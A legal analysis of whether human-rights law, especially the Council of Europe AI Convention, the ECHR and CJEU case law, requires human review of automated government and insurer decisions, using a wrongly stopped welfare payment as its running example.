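A government that wants to automate decisions without human reviewers could argue that the drafting history rules out any duty to provide them. The negotiators had a draft right to human review and removed it. They then removed even a sentence recognising the importance of such review, and the ministers ignored two official requests to restore the wording. On this argument, it would be odd for a court to read "effective procedural guarantees" as including a right that states had taken out.

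The removal of human review from the text is a strong argument against reading the zero draft's requirement into Article 15, but a weak argument that the negotiators thought human review unnecessary. They used it as the only example in their commentary on Article 15(1), which would be unlikely if they had rejected the idea. States may have deleted the clause because they wanted flexibility or because they thought other law covered the point. The talks were secret, so it is impossible to tell which motive prevailed. The deletion also does not cancel duties under other treaties. Articles 21 and 22 preserve existing human rights protections and any wider protection that a state grants.

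The claimant could argue that Article 15 offers no real protection unless it includes human review. States must mean something by "effective", the only example they give is human oversight, and the article applies only to systems that significantly affect people's rights. If an agency can meet its duty with another automated process, that process may repeat the original error.

But Article 15 places duties on states even though it doesn't require a human reviewer. Existing human rights law contains procedural guarantees, such as a fair hearing before an independent tribunal in many kinds of dispute, and states must make sure that these still work when a model was involved in the decision. Article 14 adds duties to document systems, give affected people enough information to contest a decision, and let them complain to an authority. If the claimant appeals to a tribunal, a human judge may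 examine the file anyway, though probably long after the claimant needed the money.

The claimant's argument works better in a narrower form. Suppose the agency offers only an automated appeal, which uses the same duplicate wage records and confirms the cancellation. The state has then failed to meet Article 15 because the guarantee was not effective. If only a person could have caught the error, Article 15 required human review in that case. That would not mean every automated decision needs human review, because an appeal program that detects duplicate records would also have protected the claimant.

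Both sides can also cite the Council of Europe's statement that no provision of the treaty "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". A government can argue that older treaties never mention human reviewers, so Article 15 cannot require them. The claimant can answer, as the Commissioner for Human Rights does, that the right to an effective remedy already includes human review. If so, Article 15 obliges states to keep human review available when they use AI.

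The commentary is not entirely consistent on this point, since it later refers to "specific new obligations" in the articles on remedies and safeguards. The two statements are compatible if the treaty creates new duties to implement existing rights. On that reading, whether human review is mandatory depends mainly on what those rights require.

### Thresholds and private companies

Article 15's requirement of a significant impact on human rights is a higher bar than the zero draft's, which required only an effect on a legal interest. Someone who loses a month's rent money has a good argument that the impact is significant, but someone who loses a small travel supplement may not. Ævarsdóttir warned against concluding that people below the threshold do not need human review. States don't have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, although their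 other human rights obligations still apply.

The treatment of companies changed even more than the wording on review. The zero draft covered public and private actors alike. Under the final Article 3, the Convention applies automatically only to public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it can amend that declaration at any time. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called this approach "a significant loophole" and urged member states to choose full application.

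States have already chosen different approaches to private actors. The Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records Norway's declaration that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors and Ukraine's declaration that it will take other appropriate measures. If both ratify on these terms, a private insurer's customer in Norway should have Article 15's procedural guarantees when a model stops a disability payment, while a customer in Ukraine would depend on the measures the government selects.

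When it ratified the Convention, the EU declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law may also contribute. An insurer in the EU will therefore deal with the AI Act rather than with Article 15 itself. For systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, this gives customers stronger protection than the Convention's "should", because the Act requires human oversight.

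However, the AI Act's oversight rules are the EU's chosen means of implementing the Convention, and the declaration does not make them treaty obligations. If the EU later relaxed them, other parties could object that its guarantees were no longer effective, but not that the Convention required human oversight. The two instruments also have different thresholds. A system could significantly affect someone's rights without being high-risk under the Act, and the declaration does not explain which guarantees that person would have beyond those in other EU law.

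### Status

On 23 October 2026 the Overheid.nl database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. No EU country had signed separately. Unless more member states sign, the three will have to come from the fifteen Council of Europe members on the list, which include Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

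The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. Even if four more signatories had ratified it the day after the database's October entry, it could not bind anyone before February 2027. Until the treaty enters into force, Article 18 of the Vienna Convention forbids signatories to defeat its object and purpose, but a welfare agency that stopped payments without human review would clearly not breach that rule.

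When the Convention enters into force, it will not give the claimant an international court either. States will report to the Conference of the Parties, which can make recommendations and help settle disputes between governments. The claimant would have to complain to a national authority or court. For now, any claim to a human reviewer has to rest on domestic law, EU law or the older human rights treaties.

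## The argument that states already owe human oversight as a positive obligation

The European Convention on Human Rights gives the claimant the best chance of the older treaties. It binds every Council of Europe state, and individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights. The Convention does not mention automated decisions, so the claimant would have to find a duty of human oversight in the positive obligations that the Court has developed from the treaty's general wording.

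Amoroso (2026), in *Human oversight as a procedural safeguard*, derives such a duty in five steps:

1. AI systems that make or shape decisions about people foreseeably endanger their rights.
2. States must take effective measures against foreseeable risks to rights.
3. Human oversight reduces the risks of AI decisions.
4. No technical safeguard can replace human oversight.
5. States must therefore ensure human oversight.

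Amoroso relies on scholarly works for the Court's doctrine and cites no judgments. The judgments establish a duty to act against foreseeable risks, but they leave states more freedom than his conclusion allows.

### How the Court turns a foreseeable risk into a duty

In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had ignored the warning signs. The Court held that a state breaches the right to life if its authorities knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to an identified person and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. It added that this duty must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden", because police have limited resources and cannot predict everything people do. The family lost on this point because they could not show that the police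 should have recognised a threat to life at any decisive moment.

The *Osman* test does not fit a fraud model well, because the model puts thousands of claimants at risk and nobody can name in advance the ones it will wrongly cut off. The Court's cases on dangerous activities are more useful because they concern risks to a whole population.

*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a methane explosion at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul that buried the houses below and killed 39 people. Experts had warned of the danger almost two years earlier. The Court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, from licensing to supervision, in a way that suits the particular features of each activity. The rules must also include procedures "for identifying shortcomings in the processes concerned". The Council of Europe's *CDDH Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a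 guide for government officials, repeats this passage. A procedure for finding errors is close to what supporters of a human oversight duty want, although the Court did not specify who or what must carry it out.

In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the same reasoning to natural hazards. Mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz after officials had failed to repair a damaged protective dam or set up the observation posts that experts requested. The Court found that Russia violated the right to life because it had no working alternative. But it also held that a state that fails to take one particular measure, even one that its own law provides for, may still meet its duty in another way.

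*I. v. Finland* (2008) is a closer parallel to an office that runs software. A nurse with HIV was a patient at the hospital where she worked, and she suspected that colleagues had read her file. She could not prove it because the system recorded only the five most recent consultations, and by department rather than by person. The Court found a violation of her right to private life because the hospital should have prevented unauthorised access, and her being able to sue for damages later was not enough. An agency that stops rent money and promises to correct its mistakes afterwards might face the same objection.

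The claimant would not have to prove that a caseworker would certainly have noticed the duplicate wages. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC* explains that a state is responsible if it fails to take reasonably available measures that had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". The Court set this standard in a case about social services that failed to protect children from abuse.

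### Testing the first three steps

Amoroso describes AI errors as unpredictable and sometimes unfathomable even to a system's developers. He can still claim that the risk is foreseeable, because a state can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing each instance. Nobody could have predicted the day the Istanbul tip would explode, but the risk of an explosion was foreseeable. Likewise, an agency that knows its model wrongly flags some honest people can foresee that some of them will lose money, even if it cannot tell which ones.

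The harm must also affect a right that the Convention protects. The Court treats many welfare benefits as property if domestic law entitles a person to them, so the claimant probably meets this condition. A poor film recommendation does not affect a protected right. The first step of the argument therefore holds for many AI decisions, but not all.

The second step is sound if "effective" means "reasonable and appropriate", which is roughly the Court's standard. Amoroso goes further and writes that regulators must take "the most efficient general measures" to contain the risks. The judgments above do not support this, because Turkey and Russia lost for taking far too few precautions against dangers they knew of, rather than for failing to choose the best one. If states always had to choose the most efficient measure, they would have no margin of appreciation.

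For the third step, Amoroso relies on what he calls the "semantic gap". AI systems detect statistical patterns but, in his view, do not understand what their inputs and outputs mean. They can misread a context, invent information, or give wildly wrong answers after someone slightly alters the input. A person who understands what is at stake can notice such failures. This is a plausible reason to have a doctor check an AI-written diagnosis, but a weaker reason to have a person check for the claimant's duplicate wage records, which a simple program could also catch.

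More human involvement does not always mean more protection of rights, because human review can also intrude on privacy, a problem Amoroso does not discuss. The nurse in *I. v. Finland* suffered because too many people could read her file. In *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case on the bulk interception of communications, the Court considered that the intrusion on privacy grows as the process moves from automated collection and filtering to examination by an analyst. A reviewer who opens a claimant's medical records may correct an error and still intrude on the claimant's private life. This problem doesn't defeat the third step, because a benefits agency can limit who reads a file.

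### The state usually chooses the means

The main legal difficulty is that the Court normally decides whether a state has protected people well enough, not which safeguard it should have used. In *Hatton v. the United Kingdom* (2003), residents near Heathrow Airport complained that night flights kept them awake, and they thought the government's quota system for limiting the noise was too weak. The Court held that a state must in principle have a choice between different ways of respecting private life, and found that the British scheme struck a fair balance.

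The Court did, however, find a violation of the residents' right to an effective remedy, because British courts at the time could not properly examine whether the increase in night flights was a justified limit on their rights. The welfare claimant could make a similar complaint if the only available appeal checked whether the software had run correctly but not whether the result was right.

*Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005) shows that a state can breach a positive obligation and still be free to choose how to meet it. The applicant lived beside a steel plant, in a zone where nobody should have lived under Russian law. The Court found that Russia had violated her right to respect for her home and private life because it had neither helped her move nor reduced the pollution enough. Yet the Court declined to determine exactly what Russia should have done about the pollution, and described resettlement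 as only one of many possible solutions. A claimant could similarly prove that an agency's safeguards were inadequate without establishing a right to a caseworker.

In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Court held that states have little freedom over whether to combat climate change and set suitable targets, but wide freedom over how to meet those targets. It still found that Switzerland had violated the Convention, partly because the country had not quantified its emissions limits through a carbon budget or an equivalent method.

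If the Court applied this approach to AI, a state might have to set a limit on wrongful benefit cuts, measure whether agencies stay below it, and tighten the rules when they exceed it. This demanding duty would make it harder for an agency to hide a bad model. But the state could meet it with better data, longer waits before stopping payments, or human reviewers.

### Cases in which the Court narrowed the choice

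States' freedom to choose how they protect rights has limits. The best precedent for Amoroso's argument is probably *X and Y v. the Netherlands* (1985), which he does not cite. A man sexually assaulted a 16-year-old girl with a mental disability in a private care home. Dutch law required the victim to file the criminal complaint herself, which she could not do, and did not let her father file it for her. The government argued that she could sue for damages. The Court held that this was not enough, because only criminal law could adequately deter such serious attacks on private life.

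The Court reasoned there much as Amoroso does. It started from a general duty to protect, found that the alternative could not work, and concluded that the state owed one kind of measure. This was easier because the attack was grave and concerned an intimate part of the girl's life, and because the Netherlands already used criminal law against such attacks. The Court was therefore closing a gap in an existing system and did not have to design a new one. A claimant might argue that there is a similar gap if caseworkers decide most benefit cases and only certain groups get a decision from software alone.

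According to the Council of Europe, the Court also requires laws on secretly intercepting communications in criminal investigations to include at least six safeguards. They must define the offences and the people concerned, limit the duration, and set rules for handling, sharing and erasing the data. The Court requires this detail because officials can easily abuse secret powers, and the people under surveillance usually cannot find out and object.

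In its surveillance cases, the Court considers it "in principle desirable" for a judge to do the supervising, but it accepts another body that is independent and has enough power. It has also found a breach where a judge merely endorsed the security services' actions without genuinely checking the facts. If the Court ever required human review of automated decisions, a routine signature would therefore be unlikely to satisfy it. But everyone in the surveillance cases assumed that the supervisor would be a person, so the Court had no reason to decide whether it must be.

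Sometimes the Court names a measure because it was obvious and affordable. In *Öneryıldız*, it observed that Turkey could have installed a gas-extraction system at the rubbish tip in time without straining its resources. In *I. v. Finland*, it mentioned restricting access to the staff who were treating the nurse, or keeping a log of everyone who opened her file. In both cases the Court treated the missing measure as evidence that the authorities had not done enough. It did not hold that every tip needs a gas-extraction system, and it left the Finnish hospital a choice between restricting access and logging it.

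A claimant could use human review in the same way. Suppose auditors had told the agency that its model double-counts wages, and that a ten-minute check by a caseworker would catch most of these errors. If the model stops 300 payments a night, the checks would take 50 hours, which is a day's work for about seven caseworkers. An agency that refused to hire them and did nothing else would have a weak defence. If it fixed the model instead, the lack of caseworkers would no longer be strong evidence against it.

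### From an effective safeguard to a human reviewer

States would not necessarily have to provide a human reviewer even if Amoroso is right that no technical safeguard can do everything a person does. A reviewer would catch some errors that would otherwise get through, but the Convention does not require states to prevent every error. For example, states do not have to provide a second doctor for every diagnosis, even though a second doctor would catch some of the first one's mistakes.

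Alternatives to human oversight also include non-technical measures, such as continued payment during an appeal or quick compensation. These do not require software that thinks like a person, so the fourth step does not rule them out.

To reach a duty to provide a human reviewer, Amoroso would have to show three further things:

- Without a reviewer, the remaining risk is greater than a state may leave, given the right at stake.
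- No other reasonable combination of safeguards would reduce the risk enough.
- Human review would not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

Some decisions might meet all three conditions, such as removing a child from a family on an AI system's recommendation. An error could separate a parent and child for months, and money would not repair the damage. The most important facts, such as how the child behaves around a parent, may not be in any database. Social workers already investigate such cases, so the state would not need to create a new service. It is hard to think of an adequate safeguard without a person who looks into the family's situation.

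The duplicate wage records fail the second condition. A dispute about whether someone is too ill to work falls in between. A court would have to decide, on current evidence, whether human judgement is still irreplaceable for that task.

The Court's case law on procedure may be a better starting point than the limits of AI. When a state decision interferes with private life, the Court considers the whole decision-making process, including "the extent to which the views of individuals were taken into account". This test comes from an environmental case, and the Council of Europe quotes it in its handbook. The claimant could argue that an agency that cancels a payment before anyone has heard the claimant's explanation has not taken those views into account. This argument would still hold if the software improved, because the complaint is that the agency ignored the claimant, not that its model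 was inaccurate. But it would not necessarily require a human reviewer. The state could reply that a program that reads and answers the explanation is enough, and the Court would then have to decide whether being heard means being heard by a person.

### What the Court has decided about AI

In November 2024, the registry of the European Court of Human Rights prepared *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a non-binding background paper for the judges' 2025 seminar. The registry wrote that there had not yet been "a significant number of cases" on the subject. In January 2026, the Council of Europe wrote that the Court "has yet to directly address AI", although it had ruled on technologies with AI features. None of the judgments the Council discusses required a person to review an automated decision, which suggests that no judgment of the Court had done so by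 then.

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) is the closest case. A man staged a peaceful solo protest in Moscow without notifying the authorities. Police identified him from images on social media and arrested him on the underground. The Court concluded that they had used facial recognition, found a violation of his right to private life, and called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live facial recognition. But the police had identified the right man, so an officer who checked the match would have confirmed it and the violation would still have occurred.

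In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors used software to search a large collection of documents, and the defendants complained that they could not search the full collection themselves. The Court accepted that denying them access to some of the data raised a fair-trial issue. It found no violation, because the prosecution did not know what was in the full collection either and the defendants had never formally asked a court for access. Nobody asked the Court to decide whether a person must check the software's results.

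The welfare claimant would therefore bring a new kind of case, in which software reached a wrong decision and no person examined it. The claimant could still win without a precedent, because the Court interprets the Convention in the light of present-day conditions. It reached its conclusions about rubbish tips and medical databases even though no article mentions them. It has also held that a state which claims a pioneering role in new technology "bears special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The claimant could cite that statement against a government that automated benefits before its neighbours did.

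### The verbs in the Council of Europe's handbook

The handbook is guidance from the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights, a body of government representatives. The committee writes that the handbook does not predict the outcome of future cases. Still, it shows how strong a position the committee was willing to take in January 2026. Its language varies by sector.

| Setting | Wording on human involvement | Authority cited for it |
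|---|---|---|
| Access to a court | Human oversight over decision-making "should be ensured" | An updated data protection treaty that had not entered into force |
| Screening of travellers | A person "should" carefully examine individual results | A 2016 opinion by a data protection committee |
| Social services | "Safeguards are required, including human oversight" | None |
| Recommendations on a child's schooling | Teachers and parents "must" be able to understand, evaluate and override them | None |

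The wording is strongest on social services, which is the claimant's situation, and on schools. But the Council of Europe cites no judgment for either statement, so a lawyer could not present them as settled law. The sentence on social services appears in a passage about discrimination, where human oversight is supposed to make officials evaluate the system's output critically. In a footnote, the Council of Europe warns that human involvement "is not enough by itself". In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, civil servants manually reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores, but nobody told them why the system had given those scores.

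The Council of Europe's general passages on positive obligations give Amoroso's position little support. They say that states may have to assess the risks of AI systems and take measures to reduce them. They also say that states "have an obligation" to protect people from abuses by companies, through due diligence rules, effective regulation and "oversight mechanisms throughout the AI lifecycle". These mechanisms could consist entirely of oversight by auditors and regulators. The passages were an obvious place to include human review of individual decisions among the measures that states owe, but the committee did not include it.

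### How the duty would vary

Even if the Court accepted Amoroso's argument, it would be unlikely to impose the same duty on every system. Amoroso recommends matching oversight to the risk, with more than one reviewer where errors are especially harmful. The Court's case law suggests that the duty would depend on the right at stake, the severity of the harm and who made the decision.

A state has the least discretion when a system threatens someone's life or an intimate part of their private life, so a hospital system that decides which emergency patients can wait would be a much better test case than a benefits model. In *Budayeva*, the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life but not the right to property, although the same mudslides destroyed the applicants' homes. It held that the duty to protect property from natural hazards does not necessarily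 extend as far as the duty to protect life.

The welfare claimant's property claim faces another obstacle because the Court generally respects a state's choices in social and economic policy unless they are "manifestly without reasonable foundation". The Court would probably accept a government's explanation that it automated fraud checks to save public money. But if the model flags people more often because of their nationality, sex or disability, the state needs "very weighty reasons" for the difference in treatment. The Court may also shift the burden of proof to the authorities when they alone have the relevant information, which would help a claimant who cannot inspect the model.

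In *Moskal v. Poland* (2009), the authorities granted a woman an early-retirement pension by mistake and later withdrew it. She had given up her job and lost her only income, and she waited three years for another benefit. The Court found a violation of her right to property because a state correcting its own mistake must not make the individual bear an excessive burden. It judged the severity of the harm by how suddenly she lost her income and how long she waited, and it did not prescribe how Poland should review its pension files. The welfare claimant, who may lose a home over one missed rent payment, could rely on this reasoning without proving a right to a human reviewer.

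Severity also affects what kind of review is adequate. If the agency wrongly withholds a small travel supplement, a caseworker can correct the mistake a few weeks later. If it withholds the rent money, a later review may come too late, and the state would need either a check beforehand or a rule that payments continue during an appeal.

A claimant suing a welfare agency does not need to rely on a positive obligation, because the state has to justify its own interference. The Court held in *Hatton* that broadly similar principles apply to positive obligations and interferences, since both require a fair balance. In practice, the claimant is better off against an agency than against a private actor, because the agency has to defend a specific decision it made.

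If a private insurer stops a disability payment, the claimant has to argue that the state failed to regulate insurers properly. According to the Council of Europe, states generally have a wide margin of appreciation over business activities, but this "could be significantly limited" where AI systems pose serious risks to human rights. A state might meet its duty by requiring insurers to give reasons and letting customers go to court.

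*Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) suggests what the Court might expect. A private company had read an employee's messages and dismissed him. The Court gave Romania wide discretion over whether to pass a specific law, but it set out factors that national authorities must weigh, including whether the employer warned the employee and whether a less intrusive method was available. It also held that the employee must have access to a judicial body. An insurer's customer could similarly ask for clear criteria for automated decisions and a court that can examine whether the insurer followed them. A judge would eventually look at the case, but the insurer could still stop the payment before a person had opened the file.

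## Courts that have made human review a condition of lawful automation

The Court of Justice of the European Union has been stricter than the European Court of Human Rights. In three rulings between 2017 and 2022 on governments' automated screening of travellers or telephone users, it required a person to re-examine any positive result before the authorities act on it. It based this requirement on proportionality, the test of whether an interference with a right is suitable, necessary and not excessive. Other courts have started from the right to a fair procedure, an approach that also raises the question of whether a judge has to be human.

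### How proportionality turns a safeguard into a condition

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life in Article 7 and personal data in Article 8. Article 52(1) allows a limit on these rights if the limit is set by law, leaves the essence of the right intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. For personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepts only limits that are strictly necessary. A law that lets the police search everyone's records must therefore contain clear rules and minimum safeguards against abuse. The Court considers the need for safeguards "all the greater" when computers process the data.

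If an essential safeguard is missing, the whole interference can be unlawful. A court that treats human review as such a safeguard forbids the state to run the system without it, but the state can also comply by switching the system off. This duty differs from the positive obligation that Amoroso defends, because the court does not order the state to hire reviewers. A claimant who relies on proportionality has to prove only that this system intrudes too much without human judgement, not that human judgement is irreplaceable in general.

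### From a draft agreement to a general requirement

In Opinion 1/15 (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered, at the European Parliament's request, whether a draft agreement with Canada was compatible with the Charter. Airlines would have sent Canada data on every passenger flying there from the EU, and Canadian computers would have checked it against databases and risk models before the plane landed. The Court observed that such an analysis necessarily has a margin of error because it uses unverified data and models fixed in advance. It therefore required an "individual re-examination by non-automated means" of any positive result before Canada took a measure against the passenger.

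The Court tied its human review requirement to the wording of the draft agreement, though the requirement sounds like a constitutional rule. Article 15 of the draft barred Canada from taking significantly adverse decisions "solely on the basis of automated processing", and the Court twice wrote that its requirement applied "under Article 15". The agreement failed for other reasons, such as its treatment of sensitive data. The Court did not decide what it would have required if the draft had contained no such article.

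In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided in October 2020, the EU's Court of Justice considered a French law that allowed the government to make telecommunications companies run automated analyses of their users' traffic and location data to detect terrorist threats. The Court tested the law against the EU's directive on privacy in electronic communications. Although the directive has no clause on automated decisions, the Court imposed almost the same requirement as in the Canadian case. Because the analysis has a margin of error, a person must re-examine any positive result before the state takes an individual measure, such as collecting someone's location data in real time.

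*La Quadrature du Net* is the best precedent of the three for the claim that fundamental rights can themselves require human review, because the Court had no specific clause requiring it and instead interpreted a general directive in the light of the Charter. However, human review was one of several conditions. France could analyse everyone's data only while it faced a serious threat to national security, and a court or an independent body had to be able to verify that the threat existed.

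### Five wrong results out of six

In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights organisation challenged the law implementing the EU's Passenger Name Record Directive. The Directive requires airlines to send booking data, including itineraries and payment details, to a special unit in each member state. The unit's computers compare the data with databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Someone in the unit reviews each match and decides whether to pass it on to the police or another authority.

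According to European Commission figures, reviewers rejected the match for at least five out of every six passengers whom the computers had flagged in 2018 and 2019. The figures count only the reviewers' decisions, so they don't show how many of the remaining passengers were involved in crime or how often reviewers wrongly cleared someone.

The Court did not find the system unsuitable for fighting crime, since it had already helped to identify some passengers who presented a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human check that follows. The European digital rights network EDRi disagreed in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), arguing that such an error rate makes the system unsuitable even with manual review. The Court's position is reasonable if a false match does a passenger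 little harm before someone corrects it. Every match does some harm, though, because it leads an official to study that passenger's data closely, and the Court took this into account when it assessed how serious the intrusion was.

The Court also limited the software that the units may use. The Directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held in paragraph 194 that this word excludes machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights "without human intervention or review". The Court also reasoned in paragraph 195 that if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot check the result, and the passenger may be unable to show a court that it was discriminatory.

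This is narrower than a ban on machine learning. Paragraph 194 does not clearly exclude a model that engineers train, test and then freeze so that it no longer changes its own criteria while in use. The concern about opacity in paragraph 195 would still apply if the reviewers could not find out why the model had flagged someone.

### What the reviewers have to do

Paragraphs 202 to 213 contain the most detailed rules on human review in the three rulings. Among other things, they require the following:

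- The state must give reviewers clear and precise rules, so that the unit treats similar passengers alike.
- The unit must set objective criteria for checking whether a flagged passenger may really be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the automated process discriminated.
- Reviewers must not pass on a match if they find no reasonable suspicion, or if they have reason to believe that the process led to a discriminatory result.
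- The unit must document its processing, including the individual reviews.
- The authorities that receive a match must take the reviewer's result into account and, where applicable, prefer it to the computer's.
- The authorities must make sure that an affected person can understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court.

The person does not necessarily get to see the criteria during the administrative procedure. If the case goes to court, the judges must be able to examine them, and so must the person unless state security is at stake. The Court also wanted the units, their data protection officers and the national supervisory authorities to have enough staff and equipment for their reviews.

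A welfare agency that gave its caseworkers only a fraud score and an "approve" button would fall well short of these standards. Even so, the standards may not catch every kind of error. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the Court for underestimating the risk of discrimination. A reviewer who handles one file at a time may notice an odd result but miss that the computer flags people of one nationality twice as often as others. Finding that pattern requires comparing results across many files, which is a task for institutional oversight.

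### What came from the Charter and what from the Directive

The EU legislature had already written human review into the Directive, which the Court then interpreted in the light of the Charter. The table separates the Directive's wording from what the Court's interpretation added.

| Subject | The Directive's text | The Court's addition |
|---|---|---|
| Review of matches | A person must review each match before the unit passes it on (Article 6(5) and (6)) | The suitability of the whole system depends on this review working properly |
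| Adverse decisions | Authorities may not take them only because of automated processing (Article 7(6)) | Authorities must, where applicable, prefer the reviewer's result |
| Software | The criteria must be "pre-determined" (Article 6(3)(b)) | Self-learning systems may also deprive people of an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter |
| Reviewers' work | The unit must keep records of its processing (Article 13(5)) | States must ensure clear rules and objective review criteria |
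| Court proceedings | Passengers have a right to judicial redress (Article 13(1)) | Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work |

The additions were substantial enough that one commentary on the judgment is titled *A Directive altered beyond recognition*. Still, citing *Ligue des droits humains* as if the Charter alone had produced the duty of human review would be misleading, because the Court was deciding whether the Directive was valid, and it prefers to interpret a law in a way that keeps it valid.

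If the EU repealed the articles on human review and left everything else in place, a new challenge would probably succeed, because the system would lose the check on which, according to the Court, its suitability depends. *La Quadrature du Net* supports this prediction, since the Court required a human check there even without such articles. Success would be less certain against a system that makes one error in 10,000 results, because the Court gave great weight to the number of false positives.

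### How far the reasoning reaches

The welfare agency's model has much in common with passenger screening. It analyses everyone's claims, with or without reason for suspicion, and relies on unverified wage records. Stopping a payment is clearly an individual measure that harms the claimant, who could therefore argue that a person must re-examine each flagged file before the agency stops payment. The agency could not cite terrorism to justify a serious intrusion, but it could reply that comparing wage records reveals less about a person than years of travel data.

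This argument has limits. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, so the claimant has to find a connection such as the EU's data protection rules. The rulings also concern interferences that the state carries out or orders. Against a private insurer that runs a model for its own business, the claimant would have to rely mainly on legislation. The rulings do not cover every automated output either, since the Court asked for re-examination only of results that lead to an adverse measure against an individual.

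The Court has also required human involvement outside terrorism and serious crime. In a case about illegal file sharing (C-470/21), the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) considered a French authority's access to the identities behind internet addresses. It required prior review by a court or an independent administrative body in certain situations, and held that this review may not be fully automated because a natural person has to weigh the needs of an investigation against the privacy of the people concerned.

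This reason for human involvement may outlast the one based on the margin of error. Better software could reduce false matches until human re-examination caught very little, but it would not so easily remove an objection to letting software decide how much privacy a person must give up. The ruling concerns permission to use someone's data, however, and it is uncertain whether the Court would extend the same reasoning to a benefit decision that applies fixed payment rules.

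### Facial recognition in Wales and police data in Germany

Other courts have found automated policing unlawful without making human review the remedy. Edward Bridges challenged South Wales Police in court over cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and had probably scanned his own face twice. Tomlinson (2020), in *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales*, summarises the three grounds on which he won on appeal. The use of the technology was not "in accordance with law", as Article 8 of the European Convention requires, the police had not carried out a proper data protection impact assessment, and they had breached their statutory duty to consider equality. The main legal defect was that individual officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras.

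In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, the Court of Appeal held that a "human failsafe" did not satisfy the police's equality duty. Nobody would be stopped until two people, including at least one police officer, had decided to act on a match from the facial recognition software. The lower court had counted this in the force's favour. But the equality duty concerns the process an authority follows, and the police had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges added that people also make mistakes, especially when they identify faces.

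Human involvement was therefore a useful safeguard in *Bridges*, but it could not make up for missing rules or an untested system. The Court of Appeal did not hold that the cameras would have been unlawful without human involvement. Bridges lost a separate argument on proportionality because the court considered the effect on him negligible.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a similar approach in February 2023. It announced in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) that two state laws letting the police run stored data through analysis software were unconstitutional. Its judgment, *Automated data analysis* (2023), treats each analysis as an interference with the right of everyone whose data the police use. The seriousness of the interference depends partly on how intrusively the police collected the data and partly on what the software can do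 with them. The two laws allowed potentially serious interferences without first requiring a sufficiently specific danger.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023) required oversight, but mostly of the system. If a legislature leaves technical details to the police, it must ensure that they set, reliably document and publish general criteria for the analyses. This allows data protection commissioners in particular to monitor the police. The court also thought that self-learning software needed special procedural safeguards. It did not require an officer to check every result for an analysis to be lawful.

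In both cases, much of the harm to privacy occurred before a person could have reviewed anything. An officer who rejects a false match can prevent a wrongful arrest, but the camera has already scanned the face. The Court of Justice therefore requires limits on the data and the criteria as well as human review, so a state that only added reviewers to an otherwise unlimited screening system would still lose before the Court.

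### Does a tribunal have to be human?

The right to a fair procedure could also be a basis for requiring human review. Article 6 of the European Convention entitles everyone to a fair hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law" when a court determines their civil rights and obligations or a criminal charge against them. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also requires the tribunal to be "competent". Neither treaty explicitly requires the tribunal's members to be human.

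The European Court of Human Rights defines a tribunal mainly by its function. In *Belilos v. Switzerland* (1988), it described a tribunal as a body that decides matters within its competence on the basis of legal rules, after proceedings conducted in a prescribed manner. A government might argue that software could meet this definition, because a legislature could establish it by statute and protect it from political interference, and it would have no personal ties or career interests that could influence its decisions.

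Both treaties are better read as presupposing human judges. They require the authorities to bring a detained criminal suspect promptly before "a judge or other officer", which ordinarily means a person. In *Guðmundur Andri Ástráðsson v. Iceland* (2020), the Strasbourg court held that a tribunal must consist of judges selected on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. It is hard to see how a government would assess a program's moral integrity. But the case concerned irregular appointments, and the court did not have to decide whether a machine could hear a case, so the point remains an inference.

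The UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to UN bodies, has drawn that inference explicitly. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems*, Satterthwaite (2025) concludes that the guarantee of an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". The report's recommendations use the softer "should", as recommendations normally do. Neither the conclusion nor the recommendations bind states, and the report cites no judgment to support its interpretation.

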